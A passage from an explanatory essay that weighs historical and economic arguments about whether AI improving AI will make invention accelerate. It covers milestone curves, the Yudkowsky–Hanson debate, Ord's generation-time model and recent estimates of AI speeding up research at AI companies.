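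This is a fair reply to the claim that Kurzweil made up the pattern. But it doesn't deal with a bias that all the authors share, and Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all modern. A better test would compare lists that people drew up in, say, 1500, 1700 and 1900. If each list converges on the year it was drawn up, the pattern comes from the way people remember the past.

The physicist Theodore Modis had gathered most of the lists, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In 2002 he combined 13 sets of milestones, stretching back to the Big Bang, into a single series of 28. The series includes writing, zero and decimals, and the printing press. He assumed that the milestones were equally important, so shorter gaps between them meant faster change. The data fitted an S-curve better than an exponential, and on that curve the rate of change had already peaked.

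Modis later argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil already accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects another technology to replace it. That has happened several times in computing, but it may not happen every time, and past replacements can't show how many more there will be.

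Each man's curve is only as reliable as the milestones it is based on. Modis explained that many of his dates were averages for clusters of events, and nobody has a way to check that the invention of writing was as important as the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared. The choice between the two curves also depends heavily on the last few points, which are the hardest to judge.

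The two curves lead to different forecasts. In a 2021 article, Modis wrote that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones over the previous twenty years, each as important as nuclear energy or the Internet, but that he could find none. Anyone updating the series now would surely add AI, and whether they count it as one milestone or several could determine which curve fits better.

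## What the history shows about self-improving AI

Nobody needs a list of milestones to argue that AI will speed up invention. The usual argument from history has four steps:

1. Writing, numerals, printing and organised science sped up invention.
2. They did so by improving the way people invent.
3. AI improves this too, and can do some of the inventing itself.
4. So AI should speed up invention more than any of them did.

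*Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) puts a version of this argument into equations. In them, writing and printing multiply the knowledge people can use, while AI multiplies their mental capacity and effort. The paper doesn't estimate any of these multipliers. Its equations also contain no feedback, so they describe a one-off rise in productivity.

The evidence only partly supports the historical steps. The wartime reprints and the interrupted journals are good evidence that access to knowledge speeds up research. There is much less evidence that writing or printing sped up toolmaking in general, and some of their clearest benefits were to trade.

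The claim about AI is better supported. Ord lists cases, which he calls minor, of AI helping to build AI, such as finding a faster way to multiply matrices and helping to write the code for new systems. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved several long-open conjectures in mathematics. Most of the disagreement is about the conclusion, because a better way of inventing can raise the pace of invention once without making it keep rising.

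### What earlier inventions left unchanged

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses history mainly as a contrast with self-improving AI. Advances in farming, science and computers helped people make further advances, but people could never use them to make their own brains larger or faster, so a modern chip engineer has much the same brain as a scribe at Uruk had. An AI could use its gains to run on more processors, think faster or improve its own algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be far steeper than anything in human history.

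Yudkowsky illustrates this with computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4½, and computer speed would become infinite after 36 months. He uses the example to argue that the old trend depended on engineers who thought at a constant speed, so it should stop holding once their thinking speeds up. He doesn't offer it as a forecast. He also lists many past growth curves, including the surge in European books after Gutenberg, and warns against picking one of them as the model for AI.

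Schooling time and population size also limited earlier feedback loops in invention. A new scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and a country has only so many people suited to the work. A company that has trained one AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and it can have a better model within months.

Copying may even extend to skills that books could not pass on. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, argues that earlier information technologies spread explicit knowledge, but people still had to learn judgement and know-how in person, as they did with Boyle's air pump and the lasers that Collins studied. Qi thinks language models can absorb some of this know-how from records of how people reason, and then spread it widely. But Qi also points out that scientific papers leave out most failed attempts and practical tricks, so a model that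 learns from papers will have the same gaps until it takes part in real research.

### Hanson on who gets the gains

Robin Hanson, who divides history into exponential eras, had debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky had written that a few inventions, such as science, changed the process of discovery itself, after which everything went faster. Hanson replied that, if this were true, the biggest accelerations should have followed writing and scientific thinking, but they followed farming and industry. He argued that few early farmers could write, and that what people wrote did little for farming. Farming is also thousands of years older than writing, which supports his case. He thought scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect, and guessed that the important change behind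 industry was the growth of networks of specialists.

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to predict growth rates, and that population and output are poor measures of how fast people discover things. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speed-up if earlier ones had not caused those of the past. This is a serious problem for the argument from history, but less so for Yudkowsky's own view, which depends on AI being unlike the historical cases.

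Hanson also objected that gains from invention rarely stay with the inventor. Farming and industry spread because people could see what others were doing and copy it. Engelbart's team in the 1960s came close to the ideal of a small group using its own tools to build better ones, and it understood where computing was going long before most people did. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he repeated that single projects have rarely kept powerful technologies secret for long.

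Yudkowsky accepts that human knowledge spreads beyond the people who discover it. He notes that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could still import knowledge that richer countries already had. But chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors, because they couldn't copy our ancestors' genes. Whether an AI project that falls behind can catch up depends on how much its rivals publish and whether its system can use their improvements.

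Here, the two men disagree much more about who would pull ahead than about whether growth could speed up. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson says the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, and may then double every few months.

### Whether science already improves itself

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* makes the best-known argument from the history of science against an intelligence explosion. He argued that science is already a self-improving system, since it produces instruments, mathematics and computers that scientists use to do more science. The number of researchers has also grown exponentially, but he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that mathematics was not moving much faster than in 1920.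 He thought that problems get harder, coordination gets more difficult and training takes longer, which together cancel out the gains, and he expected the same of AI.

Chollet's comparison of half-centuries is a matter of judgement, but the research on chips also found diminishing returns. Yudkowsky had described a similar pattern in 2013 and suspected that the cause was partly social, because each added researcher reduced what the others contributed. If so, AI systems that share information more easily than people do might avoid some of the loss.

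A stronger reply is that scientific discoveries have done little to increase the supply of scientists. Ord discusses a standard economic model that shows why this matters:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, with 1 meaning they never duplicate work. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent B equals −β, so growth slows.

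Suppose that the researchers are AI programs on a fixed number of chips, and that A is how efficiently they run. Doubling A doubles the number of copies, so L rises in proportion to A and B becomes λ − β. If λ is 1 and ideas get harder to find as slowly as they did for computer chips, with β at about 0.2, then B is 0.8 and growth is hyperbolic. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as in the American economy, with β at about 3, then B is −2 and growth fades. The steady progress Chollet describes is compatible with either result, because human science never had this link from discoveries back to the number of researchers. The calculation optimistically assumes that AI researchers need nothing but chips to run on.

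### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges the idea that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He thinks this claim needs very strong evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

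Thorstad also describes four things that could slow the process down. Ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single slow component can hold back a whole system. Physical limits can also slow progress, since some transistors are now only about ten atoms wide. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

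The last of these is the weakest, because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Ord points out that steady gains in chess ratings are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't settle the matter either, since in the model above it has to outweigh the growing number of AI researchers.

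Thorstad is more convincing about slow components and physical limits, especially over many rounds of improvement. He also has a good reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, and gave the example of Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high after many rounds. None of this rules out a shorter burst of acceleration, which could still be very disruptive.

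### AI as another cultural technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large AI models are a way for people to use what others have learned, rather than a new kind of mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, they compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all reorganise or summarise more information than any individual could take in.

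If AI is like writing and printing, their history is the best available guide to what it will do, and we should expect large effects that depend on schools, laws and businesses and take decades to develop, as printing's did. The comparison fits a model that has only learned to predict human text. It fits newer systems less well, because they also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and can find proofs that no human had written down.

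Printing reinforced itself by creating readers, so AI could also reinforce itself even if it is a cultural technology like print. But if AI is like print, a fast feedback loop is less likely, because people would still have to read, judge and apply what the models produce.

### Why the length of the loop matters

Ord's 2026 paper on intelligence explosions is largely about how long each round of improvement takes. He calls growth singular if it reaches infinity by a definite date, and distinguishes this from growth that is faster than any exponential but stays finite.

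Under the rule g = s·A^B, growth can't be faster than exponential and stay finite, because any B above 0 takes A to infinity in a finite time. Other rules allow this, such as one where the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. The growth rate then doubles each time A is squared, but A is still finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

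Few rules behave like this when the equations are smooth. But a real AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help, so improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He proves that growth is singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an unlimited one.

| Time for each generation | Gain in each generation | Result |
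|---|---|---|
| Always one year | Ability is squared | Faster than any exponential, but finite at every date |
| 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on | Ability is squared | Still finite at every date: a million generations take about 14 years |
| 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on | One unit is added | Infinite after two years |

A tiny constant gain per cycle of improvement is enough if the cycles shorten fast enough, but even squaring a system's ability every cycle can't make up for cycles that don't. Yudkowsky shows how much delay matters with the example of the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction took two minutes to double because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

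This is the clearest way in which AI differs from writing and printing. If a human researcher takes 25 years to raise and train and a new AI model takes four months, there are 75 generations of AI for each generation of researchers. (Scientists could always use one another's results much sooner than that, so schooling limited the number of researchers more than the speed of each discovery.)

Ord doubts that the AI loop can keep shrinking towards zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly be exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the loop, then become exponential again at a much faster rate once the loop stops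 shrinking, and finally plateau. In the growth rule, B would be above 0 only while AI is shortening the loop.

### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires B to be above 0 at the time, but not forever.

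In their main loop, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

(algorithms' response to research) × (research's response to AI capability) × (capability's response to algorithms) > 1

The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that companies put into research. Because the two have grown at about the same rate, the algorithms' response to research inputs is estimated at 1.

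Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. Algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. Since efficiency has grown only as fast as research effort, each further 15% takes about 15% more research. So if a model that scores one point higher lets a company do more than 15% more research, progress speeds up.

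The actual productivity gain per point is the least certain number. Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model released with that agent. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But both figures are averages since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing.

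The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. With a lower estimate they cite, 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Their conclusion that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration is a reasonable best guess, but revising one estimate could change it.

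Even if AI passes the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency, but further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think acceleration may come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, without a similar speed-up in the wider economy. However, the 15% threshold leaves out a loop that could add to the acceleration, in which better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips.

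### Evidence from inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. This evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

| Evidence | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Workers' own estimates |
| Anthropic's 2026 staff survey | About 4 times as productive | Workers' own estimates |
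| Code at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines per engineer per day | Amount of code, whatever its value |
| Research decisions at Anthropic, April 2026 | AI beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Judgement on individual decisions |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | The share of research computing used to run coding AI grew 100-fold | How much the company uses AI |

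All five point the same way, but none of them measures how much faster research is advancing. Workers' estimates can also be badly wrong. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. The pace of research is closer to what matters than lines of code. But AI could double a lab's pace once and then speed it up no further, which would raise s in the growth rule and leave B unchanged. To tell whether the speedup is growing, researchers would need to know how much each successive model adds, and how much of the improvement came from extra staff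 and chips. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and they ask the companies to publish this and other figures that would help.
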